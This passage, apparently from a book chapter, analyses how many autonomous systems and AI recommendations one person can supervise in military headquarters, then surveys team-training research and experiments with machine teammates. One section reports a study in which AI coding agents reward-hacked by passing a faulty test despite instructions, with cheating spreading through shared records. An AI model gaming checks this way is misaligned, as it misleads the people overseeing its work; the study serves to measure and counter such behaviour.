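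Devitt's directive is a more specific remedy. It would state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and what behaviour the commander has authorised, and it would require records for review. Armed forces could set the same requirements for decision-support systems. For the strike on the yard, the record would show who had allowed 40 recommendations into a ten-minute queue, what the approving officer saw and for how long, and whether the report about the families was available to anyone who could have stopped the missile. An officer whom the record clears should not be blamed, and the person who set the queue should expect to explain it.

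## How many AI systems one person can supervise

An officer can calculate beforehand that one commander will not have time to review 40 recommendations in ten minutes. Robotics researchers developed this kind of calculation in the early 2000s, when robots were becoming autonomous enough for one person to supervise several. It is based on the supervisor's fixed amount of time and the share of it that each system needs.

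### The supervisor's time budget

Neglect tolerance is how long a system can run without human attention before its performance falls below an agreed threshold. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* with a simple robot that drives in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time (NT) is how long it keeps making adequate progress after an instruction. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor then needs to understand the robot's situation and get it working properly again.

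Each robot takes IT minutes of attention in every cycle of NT + IT minutes. Its share of the supervisor's time is therefore IT/(NT + IT). Fan-out, the number of systems one person can supervise at acceptable performance, is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reaches the same result by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect period. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 12 minutes (its neglect period) and then needs 3 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the supervisor can attend to four other drones, so she can supervise five drones.

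The formula applies to identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to attend to all the others. Suppose three drones each need 3 minutes of attention, but one of them can fly alone for only 4 minutes. Attending to the other two takes 6 minutes, so one person cannot supervise all three, even if the other two can fly alone for so long that the team's average neglect time would be sufficient.

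Neglect time also depends on things other than the robot's skill. It is shorter in cluttered surroundings. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower, and that users who distrust a robot intervene sooner. It also depends on the performance threshold, so a headquarters that accepts poorer performance can claim that one person can supervise more drones, even though the software and the operator are the same.

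### What waiting does to the limit

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor notices every problem at once and is free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT), either because the operator is busy with another vehicle or because she has not noticed the problem:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

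One minute of waiting per interaction reduces the limit in the drone example from five to four, since 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4. The formula adds this minute to the interaction time even if the supervisor spends it on another drone, because the waiting drone is already performing below the threshold.

Cummings and Mitchell intend this as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a person can manage. Four drones that each need 3 minutes in a 16-minute cycle would keep the supervisor busy 75 per cent of the time. Earlier studies they cite found that operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. To stay below that level, the supervisor could handle only three drones.

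In a test of the idea, 12 people, most with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. They had 90 to 120 minutes of training and then two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Each person used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, and the next showed it as a timeline. A third version also flagged busy periods and recommended changes. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

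Problems that the operators had not noticed caused 63 per cent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula for the harder session, the predicted limit fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, depending on the software. It fell least with the most automated version, but the fall was still 36 per cent, so even operators who had little to do except veto and replan failed to notice some problems.

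The version that recommended changes did badly under pressure. It flagged conflicts that had not yet happened, which encouraged its users to keep perfecting the schedule. They became absorbed in this and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so this is weak evidence about any particular design, but it suggests that decision support can take up the attention it was meant to save.

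### A queue of recommendations

The same time budget applies to people who review recommendations. If 40 recommendations arrive in an hour and each takes 3 minutes to review, the work takes 120 minutes. Two reviewers have 120 minutes between them in that hour, so their load is 100 per cent. Adding a third reviewer reduces the load to 67 per cent.

Two reviewers would keep up only if each new recommendation arrived just as one of them became free. In practice, recommendations arrive in bunches, and reviewers cannot work ahead while they are idle. Queueing theory gives the average wait if recommendations arrive at random (a Poisson process) and review times are exponentially distributed with an average of 3 minutes.

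| Reviewers | Recommendations per hour | Load | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 70% | About 3 minutes |
| 2 | 36 | 90% | About 13 minutes |
| 2 | 40 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 3 | 40 | 67% | Just over 1 minute |

At 90 per cent load, each reviewer has an average of six free minutes an hour, but a rocket launcher due to leave in ten minutes has about a 44 per cent chance of being gone before anyone looks at the recommendation. Reviewers therefore have a reason to hurry well before they are fully occupied.

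Reviewers can keep up by shortening reviews. Suppose 60 recommendations arrive in an hour and three reviewers cut each review from 3 minutes to 2. Their load falls from 100 to 67 per cent and the queue stays short, so a commander who monitors only the queue will think the section is coping. If a full review includes a minute each on the images, the reports from other units and the list of protected sites, the reviewers may have kept up by dropping one of the three. To detect this, the headquarters has to record how long each review took and which evidence the reviewer opened.

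Even a brief surge can leave a backlog that outlasts it. Three reviewers can handle at most 60 recommendations an hour. If 80 arrive in one hour, 20 are left over, and when the rate falls back to 40 the reviewers need another full hour to clear them. Adding two reviewers from a neighbouring section would bring the load during the surge down to 80 per cent. Alternatively, corps could let brigades decide half of the cases, which would leave 40 for its own three reviewers and bring their load down to 67 per cent. Both measures are practical uses of agile command and control, and both give reviewers at least 3 minutes for each recommendation. They work only if the extra reviewers already know the tool and the brigades have people free to decide the cases.

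By the same calculation, reviewing the corps commander's 40 recommendations in ten minutes would take 12 people working without a pause, or 18 people each busy 67 per cent of the time. A headquarters with one commander must either send him far fewer recommendations or let other people decide most of them.

### Ethical neglect tolerance

Miller, who proposed the map of decision authority in the HFM-322 workshop report, also introduced the term "ethical neglect tolerance" for how long a system can run unattended before the risk of unacceptable conduct becomes too high. The term replaces the performance threshold with an ethical one. A drone that keeps exactly to its planned speed and route may still do something its commander would forbid, such as passing over an unforeseen funeral.

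To calculate the ethical neglect time, a headquarters would first have to define what counts as a breach and what chance of one it will accept. It would then have to measure how often the system meets situations it would mishandle without intervention. Suppose trials find one such situation in every 100 hours of flight, and the commander accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach in each unattended period. The ethical neglect time is then about 6 minutes. With 3 minutes of interaction per drone, fan-out falls from five drones to three, even though the drones fly as well as before.

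Measuring how often rare breaches happen takes many hours of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that breaches happen less than once in 100 hours, testers need about 300 hours without a breach. For less than once in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000. The rate also varies with place and time. A drone may be safe to ignore for an hour over open desert but for only seconds near a clinic, so an average over both would overstate how long a supervisor can safely ignore it near the clinic.

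The headquarters would also have to measure whether a supervisor who looks at the right moment recognises the breach and can still stop it. A supervisor who checks often will still miss the breach if the screen does not show the funeral. For an irreversible act, such as firing a missile, a commander may reasonably set the neglect time at zero, and the formula then gives a fan-out of one.

### One commander and a hundred robots

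The roboticist Julie Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier experiments with ground robots, workload rose with the number of robots and performance often suffered. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm. The evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms of small drones and ground vehicles in mock towns on army training sites.

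In the final exercise, in November 2021, one commander at a time directed the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. Half of the shifts with workload data combined real and simulated vehicles, and several of those shifts had more than 100 vehicles in total. Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates over 12 shifts, 377, or about 3 per cent, were in the overload range.

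A hundred robots is far more than the fan-out formula would normally allow, but the commander directed them in groups rather than one by one. In an account by Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments. A commander might order a group to survey a building, and the software would choose suitable vehicles, plan their routes and replace drones whose batteries ran low. Each group counts as one system in the supervisor's time budget. A supervisor who can manage five systems can therefore manage 100 robots if each system is a group of 20.

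The commanders struggled when this grouping failed. One of them felt overloaded when he could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to select them individually. Once, he had to pick out only simulated drones from a launch area where a mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while communication faults kept interrupting the system. A commander described working with position data at least half a minute old as "flying blind".

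Workload also rose with tempo. On the day senior visitors watched, the team launched as many vehicles as possible at once, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. An average of 3 per cent over a whole exercise is therefore a poor guide to the busiest half-hour, when a commander may have the most serious decisions to make.

Several features of the trial make 100 an optimistic figure for other headquarters. Only two people served as commander, and both had been on the project since 2017. Other team members changed batteries, watched for safety and passed on instructions. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker into the headset, so they estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from a model of one person supervising one drone. Printed tags marked the hostile fighters, civilians and bombs, so the commander did not have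 to judge whether the software had identified them correctly. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct a large swarm, but it does not show how many lethal decisions the same person could review.

In the last shift, the two commanders worked together and divided the town between them. One said this lowered his workload, but the other felt it raised the workload, because they had to talk more and figure out whose orders had caused events near the boundary. The calculation for a third reviewer does not include this extra coordination, so the real gain will be somewhat smaller than the fall from 100 to 67 per cent.

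### When AI agents fail together

A software engineer who directs several coding agents and reviews their work is limited by time in the same way as the drone supervisor. If each agent works for 12 minutes and its code takes 3 minutes to review, she can supervise at most five. But that works only if the agents' failures are spread out over time. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state the usual assumption that the systems perform independent tasks, but coding agents often read and build on one another's work, so their failures may cluster.

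Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested AI agents for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit the tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

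Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 4 per cent cheated when the record contained only honest work, but 94 per cent cheated once it contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Suppose the engineer has 20 such agents on one problem and needs 15 minutes to find and redo each bad piece of code. If the agents cheat independently at the 7 per cent rate, she should expect one or two cheats and about 20 minutes of repairs. If one accepted cheat spreads through the record, she may have 19 cheats and almost five hours of repairs.

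Agents can also fail together without reading each other's work. Vaid added one sentence to the instructions, saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. With no teammate's work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without the sentence. A supervisor who gives every agent the same instructions can therefore cause the same fault in many of them at once.

Rejecting bad work did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated, perhaps because the rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could read the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

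The effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so an organisation should test the model it uses in the setting where it will work. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. No people took part, so the results concern the failures a supervisor may face, not how well she would handle them.

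A slow review can do more harm when agents share a record. In the fan-out formula, a system that waits for attention harms only its own performance, but a bad submission to a shared record can influence other agents for as long as it waits for review. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, the cheating rate was 20 per cent when the cheat carried no label and 82 per cent when the system had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before acceptance. A supervisor who finds the first cheat late will probably have to check the work of every agent that could read it.

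## How team training works in human crews

Two analysts on loan from a neighbouring section can help clear a backlog only if they can work with the people already there. They may read images expertly but not know who in the room has spoken to the reconnaissance team, or that "clear" from the day shift means only that the images show no civilians, not that anyone has checked the list of protected sites. *The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes taskwork, the technical skills of a job, from teamwork, the ways members combine those skills. A surgeon's technique is taskwork, and the communication between surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist is teamwork.

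The crew of United Airlines Flight 173 had ample technical skill. In December 1978 they circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but neither made the captain grasp how little remained. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. US investigators blamed the captain for neglecting the fuel and his crew's warnings. They also found that the other two men had either not fully understood the danger or not gotten their concern across.

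Groups can also fail by discussing the wrong facts. Grote and Kozlowski (2023), in *Teamwork doesn't just happen*, summarise research on teams whose members share some facts but each know others that the rest don't. These teams talked far more about the shared facts, by two standard deviations, and were eight times less likely to reach the correct decision than teams in which everyone had all the information. In the strike on the walled yard, the whole headquarters has seen the rocket launcher, but perhaps only one officer has read that families are sheltering next door, so the group could easily spend its four minutes discussing the launcher.

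### What the training changes

Much team training aims to build shared mental models, which are similar or compatible expectations about the task, the equipment and each other's roles. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of a 2022 US National Academies report, explains that these models let members anticipate what a colleague will do or need. To measure them, researchers often ask each member how closely pairs of concepts, such as "low fuel" and "divert", are related, and then compare the answers. Because a crew can agree on something false, researchers may also compare the answers with an expert's.

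Members also need to know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. The brigade commander doesn't need to know how the software classifies vehicles if she knows which of her staff took the course. In the meta-analyses that Grote and Kozlowski summarise, transactive memory correlated with team performance at 0.44 and shared mental models at 0.32, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The gap was wider for performance under changing conditions, at 0.30 against 0.13. A headquarters that expects to reorganise during a crisis may therefore gain more from teaching people whom to ask than from giving everyone the same understanding. These are correlations, however, and teams that work well together probably also learn more about one another.

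Closed-loop communication is a simpler habit. An officer orders a team to hold fire on the yard, the team leader repeats the order, and the officer confirms that the leader heard it correctly. This catches a wrong grid reference or a message that never arrived, but it does not show whether the team leader understood why he should hold fire or for how long.

Mutual monitoring means watching colleagues' work for errors and signs of overload, and backup means stepping in when they need help. Both depend on the knowledge already described, because an analyst cannot notice that the legal adviser has skipped a check unless she knows what he normally checks. Both also take time, so a section working at full capacity has nobody free to check a colleague's work, however well its members have trained.

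### Learning a colleague's job

In cross-training, people learn about their teammates' jobs. They may hear another job described, watch someone do it, or do it themselves for a while. An analyst might spend a shift with the reconnaissance liaison and discover that his reports reach her screen 20 minutes late.

Volpe and colleagues (1996) tested cross-training with 80 male students, who worked in pairs on a simulated flying task under high or low workload. The pairs with cross-training communicated better, worked together better and performed better. The benefit did not depend on workload, although the researchers had expected it to. Marks and colleagues (2002) compared the three depths of cross-training in two laboratory experiments. Cross-training gave team members more similar mental models of how they should interact, and those models improved performance by improving coordination and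 backup.

Both experiments used newly formed teams and jobs that people could learn quickly. Few headquarters could rotate an analyst through the legal adviser's post, because she could not learn enough law to do the job safely. But she could still learn which facts he needs and how long he takes, which are the parts of his job that affect hers.

### Crew resource management

The loss of Flight 173 and similar accidents led NASA to hold a workshop in 1979, after which airlines developed crew resource management. It trains crews to use all the people and information available to them. Trainees study accidents in the classroom, then practise briefings, cross-checks and ways of challenging a colleague. Many courses end with a full simulated flight in which something goes wrong, followed by a discussion of how the crew handled it.

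Evaluators measure attitudes with questionnaires, knowledge with tests, and behaviour with trained observers in the simulator or cockpit. A meta-analysis, *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008), found that the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average.

Grote and Kozlowski note that fatal aircraft accidents in the United States have fallen continuously since the federal government began requiring team training for airline crews. Aircraft, navigation and air traffic control also improved during that period, so it is unclear from the trend how many accidents the training prevented.

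### Guided self-correction and the debrief

The US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. One of its products was guided team self-correction, in which the crew finds its own mistakes with help from an instructor.

Before an exercise, the instructor explains four aspects of teamwork: exchanging information, delivering messages clearly, supporting one another, and showing initiative and leadership. During the exercise, instructors note examples of each. Afterwards, the instructor briefly recounts what happened, then takes the four aspects in turn and asks the crew for good and bad examples of each from its own performance. The crew ends by setting goals for the next exercise. An ordinary debrief goes through events in chronological order, which makes it harder to see that a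 missed radar report at 10:05 and a missed order at 10:40 were the same kind of failure.

Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (2008) tested the two kinds of debrief on navy personnel. Guided self-correction produced more accurate mental models of teamwork in one study, and better teamwork and outcomes in another.

TADMUS researchers also trained crews to send information before anyone asked for it. They measured this with an anticipation ratio, the number of messages that provide information divided by the number that request it. A crew that makes 60 reports and 20 requests has a ratio of 3. Under stress, a high ratio saves the time that questions would take. In an experiment by Entin and Serfaty (1999), teams that had practised adapting their coordination in this way performed better than a control group. One weakness of the measure is that a crew can raise its ratio by sending many reports that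 nobody needs.

The debrief has since spread well beyond the navy. In *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospital teams to recount the event accurately, work out why it happened, agree on changes and reinforce what went well. Keiser and Arthur (2021), whom Grote and Kozlowski cite, combined results from 915 teams in 61 articles and found that debriefs improved outcomes by an average of 0.79 standard deviations, a large effect. The individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.83, so some debriefs probably achieved little.

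What makes a debrief work is less certain. Hughes, Gregory and colleagues (2016) found in *Saving Lives* that healthcare team training was less effective when it included feedback, which seems to contradict the results for debriefs. The kind of feedback may explain the difference, since an instructor's verdict can make people defensive, while a crew's own examples are harder to dismiss. Neither result comes from a direct test of that explanation.

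### Practice with disruption

Cross-training and guided self-correction are meant to give team members shared knowledge. Perturbation training puts more emphasis on practicing interaction. Trainers disrupt a team's routine so that its members have to find new ways to coordinate. For example, they might cut the communication link between two people so that a message has to go through a third.

Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen tested perturbation training in *Training adaptive teams* (2010). Teams of three operated a simulated drone, with one member flying it, one taking photographs and one planning the route. Some teams learned a fixed procedure for passing information, some received cross-training, and the rest received perturbation training, in which trainers disrupted their communication. All the teams then flew missions under new conditions. The teams with perturbation training outperformed the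 others in two of the three critical test missions. Cross-training increased shared knowledge, but the cross-trained teams were not the most adaptable overall.

The result fits a related study by the same researchers, *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), in which teams with mixed membership and little history of working together adapted better than established teams. A long-standing crew may rely on one smooth routine and have no alternative when that routine fails. But constantly shuffling crews would erode their knowledge of who knows what, so commanders should be wary of doing it.

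This is probably the most relevant of the four methods for agile command and control. A headquarters could practise losing its link to the legal adviser, or handing half its cases to the brigades, before it has to do either in a real operation. The evidence comes from small teams on a simulated task, whereas a headquarters of 200 people has many more links that can fail. Trainers would also have to choose disruptions that resemble real ones, since a crew that has practised only radio failures may not cope when the radio works but the map is wrong.

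### How large the effects are

The best-known meta-analysis of team training, by Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues (2008), combined 93 correlations from 2,650 teams. According to Grote and Kozlowski, it found that training correlated at 0.42 with what teams knew, 0.35 with their attitudes, 0.44 with how they worked together and 0.39 with performance. Training therefore accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences in performance (0.39 squared). An earlier meta-analysis, *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007), found a small-to-moderate improvement from cross-training, coordination training and guided self-correction taken together.

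McEwan and colleagues used stricter rules. They included only studies that compared trained teams with untrained ones, and they excluded courses that also taught technical skills, because the technical training might have caused any improvement. This left 72 training programmes with 8,439 participants. Training improved teamwork by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.43 to 0.94). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained team worked together better than about 75 per cent of untrained teams. Team performance also improved. Results varied widely between programmes, so the average does not reliably predict the effect of any one course.

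Hughes and colleagues covered 129 healthcare studies with 23,018 participants and found effects of 0.37 to 0.89 standard deviations. Medical Xpress carried a university press release about the result under a memorable but easily misread headline, *Team-trained health care staff can reduce patient deaths by 15 percent* (2016).

Salas, Zajac and Marlow (2018), in *Transforming Health Care One Team at a Time*, give 13 per cent for mortality and explain that such figures are converted effect sizes. The conversion starts from the share of untrained groups that the average trained group would beat. With no effect, that share is 50 per cent. An effect size of 0.33 raises it to 63 per cent, and the reported figure is the increase of 13 percentage points. The press release appears to use the same conversion, since an effect size of 0.89 gives the 31 per cent reported there for learning. A hospital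 with 100 deaths a year therefore cannot expect team training to prevent 13 or 15 of them.

The kind of outcome matters as much as the size of the effect. Evaluators commonly sort outcomes into four levels that the psychologist Donald Kirkpatrick devised. *Simulation-enhanced interprofessional education in surgery*, a 2026 review of team simulations for surgical staff, sorted 68 studies by these levels.

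| Level | What evaluators measure | Example from the analyst's headquarters | Share of the surgical studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Whether trainees liked the course and found it useful | She rates the course 4 out of 5 | 47% |
| Learning | Changes in attitudes, knowledge or skill | She can explain when the software mistakes tankers for launchers | 28% |
| Behaviour | What trainees do at work | She asks for a second look during a real shift | 18% |
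| Results | Effects on the organisation or the people it serves | The headquarters approves fewer wrong targets | 7% |

Almost half of the studies recorded only what trainees thought of the course. This is weak evidence because Hughes and colleagues found that improvement begins with learning, which leads to changed behaviour and then to better results. Salas, Zajac and Marlow point out that enjoying a course does not appear to start this process. Knowledge may not be enough either. *Team training in the real world*, a randomised trial with six American teams that handle child-abuse cases, found that training increased knowledge of teamwork, but before the training that knowledge had not correlated with the use of teamwork skills. The trial also had too few teams to test whether team performance changed.

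Study designs are often weak too. Of the 146 healthcare evaluations covered by Hughes and colleagues, only 19 both used a separate comparison group and measured people before and after training. *Simulation-based team training in time-critical clinical presentations in emergency medicine*, a 2021 review of 13 studies, found none that measured patient outcomes and only one that checked whether trainees retained what they had learned. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments*, a 2026 review, found improvements in knowledge and attitudes but rated the quality of that evidence low to moderate.

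The research gives good reason to expect that team training will improve how people work together, and moderate reason to expect that it will improve performance. There is much less evidence that it reduces deaths or accidents. A military headquarters would find it even harder to collect such evidence, because wrong strikes are rarer than hospital complications and the headquarters may never learn that it made one.

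### Speaking up and psychological safety

On Flight 173, the two junior men needed to do more than mention the fuel. Courses now teach people to challenge in steps. They first state a concern, then say that it affects safety, and finally tell the team to stop. Trainees rehearse the words in a simulator until they can say them under pressure. Several studies in the 2026 surgical review reported that people spoke up more and disagreed openly more often after training. *Non-technical skills in acute care*, a review of 17 earlier reviews, lists speaking up across the hierarchy among the skills junior doctors need.

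A trained person may still keep quiet if she expects to suffer for speaking up. In 1999 Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, defined psychological safety as "the shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, members of teams with more psychological safety asked for help, discussed errors and sought feedback more often. Teams that learned in these ways also performed better.

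In her earlier work in hospitals, nursing units with better leadership recorded more medication errors, probably because their staff were willing to report them. If reports of AI errors rise after a training course, a headquarters should therefore not assume that the course has failed.

Later evidence broadly supports the concept of psychological safety. Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing and learning, and with better performance. Most of this research relies on surveys, so the association may arise partly because good performance makes people feel safe. Leaders seem to have a large effect on how psychologically safe people feel. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) surveyed staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns and found that they felt safer where leaders invited and valued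 their contributions. Nurses and respiratory therapists generally felt less safe than doctors, but the gap was smaller under inclusive leaders.

Rejecting a machine's recommendation may look easier than contradicting a captain, because software cannot take offence. But her superiors bought the software, set its limits and see her refusals, so the analyst takes much the same personal risk. The effect of blame on her choice is simple to calculate. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that the target is valid, *A* the blame for approving a wrong target and *R* the blame for refusing a valid one. If she wants only to avoid blame, she will approve whenever

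*p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*)

If headquarters blames wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally, the analyst approves any target she thinks is more likely valid than not. If it blames only refusals, she approves everything. For her to demand 95 per cent confidence, headquarters would have to blame a wrong approval 19 times as much as a wrong refusal. Most analysts have better motives than avoiding blame, but an organisation that relies on those motives while punishing refusals undermines its own safeguard.

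Analysts who can refuse without blame may refuse too often, and a launcher left alone may kill people. The headquarters can manage this risk by recording the reason for each refusal, reviewing mistaken refusals and mistaken approvals together, and retraining analysts who often err in one direction. Protection from blame should cover honest mistakes but not careless ones.

### When a member is a machine

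Human crews begin training with a great deal of knowledge that no course teaches. They know that a colleague who has gone silent may be struggling, and that an order to protect a convoy does not permit them to destroy a school. A machine may lack this understanding, and it can perform well for weeks before a case exposes the gap. The National Academies committee judged in 2022 that AI systems fell substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate. It concluded that human-AI teams would outperform people or AI alone only if the people could predict the system's behavior, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions using its input and control it in time.

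The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would drop the word "teammate" because it implies abilities that designers may not deliver. The committee kept the word because it emphasizes coordination and mutual support, and pointed out that armed forces have long worked with animals. A search dog contributes to a rescue team without searching as a person would. The comparison suggests a modest aim for training: teaching handlers what the animal or machine can do, how it signals and when it fails. The comparison is limited, though, because dogs change slowly and handlers can read their body language.

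AI has advanced a long way since 2022, most visibly in language. Current models can take an order in ordinary words, ask about an ambiguity, propose a plan and repeat an instruction back. They can also work on long tasks in teams of agents. A crew can therefore use closed-loop communication with a model and question it in a debrief, which would have been impractical with most of the systems the committee considered. Researchers have also begun to test crews with artificial members.

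Explaining intent remains harder. The committee cites NASA researchers who want people and machines to exchange goals and reasons, and automation to show what it is doing and why. A modern model readily gives a reason for its choice, but that reason may be a plausible account produced afterwards rather than the actual cause. People do this too, but a crew that has worked with a colleague for several years has learned which of that colleague's explanations to doubt.

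Updates to AI models have probably become a bigger problem. Crews build mental models of one another slowly, and a person's habits rarely change suddenly. Suppliers now replace AI models within months, and a new version may be better on average yet fail on cases that the old one handled. An analyst who has learned to check every water tanker may keep checking them after an update fixes the fault, and miss the new version's tendency to mistake buses for troop carriers. Before each update goes live, the headquarters could run the new version on a fixed set of difficult cases and have the crew work through the cases it answers differently from the old one.

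## Experiments on training people with machine teammates

In the 2010s and early 2020s, researchers tried human team training methods on teams that included a machine. The machines were scripted characters, models of human thinking or small learning programs, all much simpler than current AI models. Although the machines are outdated, the experiments are still useful evidence of how people adapt to a machine teammate and of what an experimenter has to measure before drawing conclusions about control.

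### A drone with three seats

The standard task comes from a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, led by Nancy Cooke, who also worked on the perturbation study with human crews. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the set-up. Three people fly a simulated drone on missions of up to 40 minutes and photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the limits on speed and altitude. The pilot controls heading, speed and altitude. The photographer sets the camera and needs the aircraft at a suitable height and speed. They communicate by text chat.

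Every photograph requires three exchanges. The navigator sends information about the target, the pilot and photographer negotiate height and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. The researchers score the timing of these exchanges. If *I*, *N* and *F* are the times of the information, the negotiation and the feedback, the coordination score is

κ = (*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *N*)

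If the information arrives at minute 0, the negotiation takes place at minute 2 and the photographer confirms the picture at minute 5, the score is 5/3, or about 1.7. A score below 1 would mean that the pilot and photographer negotiated before the navigator sent the information. The formula measures only the order and spacing of these events, so a crew can score well even if it passes on a wrong altitude.

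The task suits research on machine teammates because software can take the pilot's seat, and the two people cannot finish a mission without it.

### The software pilot

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a software pilot on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory, perception and action. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it handled ordinary chat badly. It would probably not recognise "haere" as the waypoint "H-area", for example. The researchers therefore gave the human participants message templates and warned them against abbreviations and typing errors. A current language model would have little trouble with "haere", so the results on language are out of date, but the results on the timing of messages may still hold.

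*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared ten crews that had the software pilot, ten that had a novice human pilot, and ten whose pilot was an experimenter who knew the task and followed a script for sending and requesting information in good time. Overall, crews with the software did as well as crews of three novices, but they dealt with each target less efficiently. Crews with the experienced pilot did best.

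The 2016 report by Cooke and colleagues gives more detailed figures for what is almost certainly the same experiment, since the design and size match. The participants were 70 students, 60 of them men, and each crew flew five missions in a single seven-hour session.

| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
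| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 15 | 19 | 26 |

The difference in mission score between the software crews and the novice crews was not statistically significant. The software pilot's own scores in tests with artificial partners were a poor guide to how it would work with people. It averaged 889 over 120 test runs before the experiment, when simple programs filled the other two seats, but 608 with people in those seats. Its scores with people also varied three times as much as those of the novice pilots. It stopped responding in four missions, for which the researchers had to estimate the scores.

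Only the crews with an experienced pilot improved from mission to mission, while the crews with a software pilot got worse. Novice crews asked half as many questions about one another's status in the last mission as in the first, but the software crews kept asking at the same rate. Cooke and colleagues take this as a sign that the software crews never learned to anticipate what their teammates needed. That may be right, but the software crews asked far fewer questions from the start, about 6 a mission compared with 14 in the novice crews. They may have talked less because their pilot understood so little.

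The measure closest to control was how crews responded to surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. The odds of a correct response were about four times as high with the experienced pilot as with a novice, and about seven times as high as with the software. This measure shows whether a crew kept up with events, but not whether the two people would have noticed a mistake by their pilot or what they would have done about it.

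### Training crews for a pilot that fails

The experienced pilot seemed to change how the other members behaved. When one person sends information promptly, the others start to do so as well, an effect researchers call entrainment. Johnson, Demir and colleagues tried to use this effect for training in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021).

The researchers recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 and put them in pairs as navigator and photographer. The pilot was a researcher in another room who followed a script, but the researchers told each pair that it was a computer program with limited language. This let them stage failures that nobody would deliberately build into real software, although a scripted pilot could not fail in ways they had not thought of.

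Every pair studied slides for 30 minutes and then flew a 40-minute training mission. The control group of ten pairs learned only the basic task. The other 20 pairs learned the same basics with one of two additions:

- In coordination training, the slides explained who held which information. During the training mission, the pilot sent or requested information after 20 seconds instead of 60, and so set an example of good timing.
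- In calibration training, the slides described the pilot as still in development and prone to mistakes. During the training mission it failed to answer a message, and a researcher prompted the pair to send the message again.

All the crews then flew five more missions. The first went normally. In the others, the researchers staged failures of the pilot's understanding or decisions, which they called autonomy failures, and failures of the equipment, which they called automation failures.

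| Failure | What happened | What the crew had to do |
|---|---|---|
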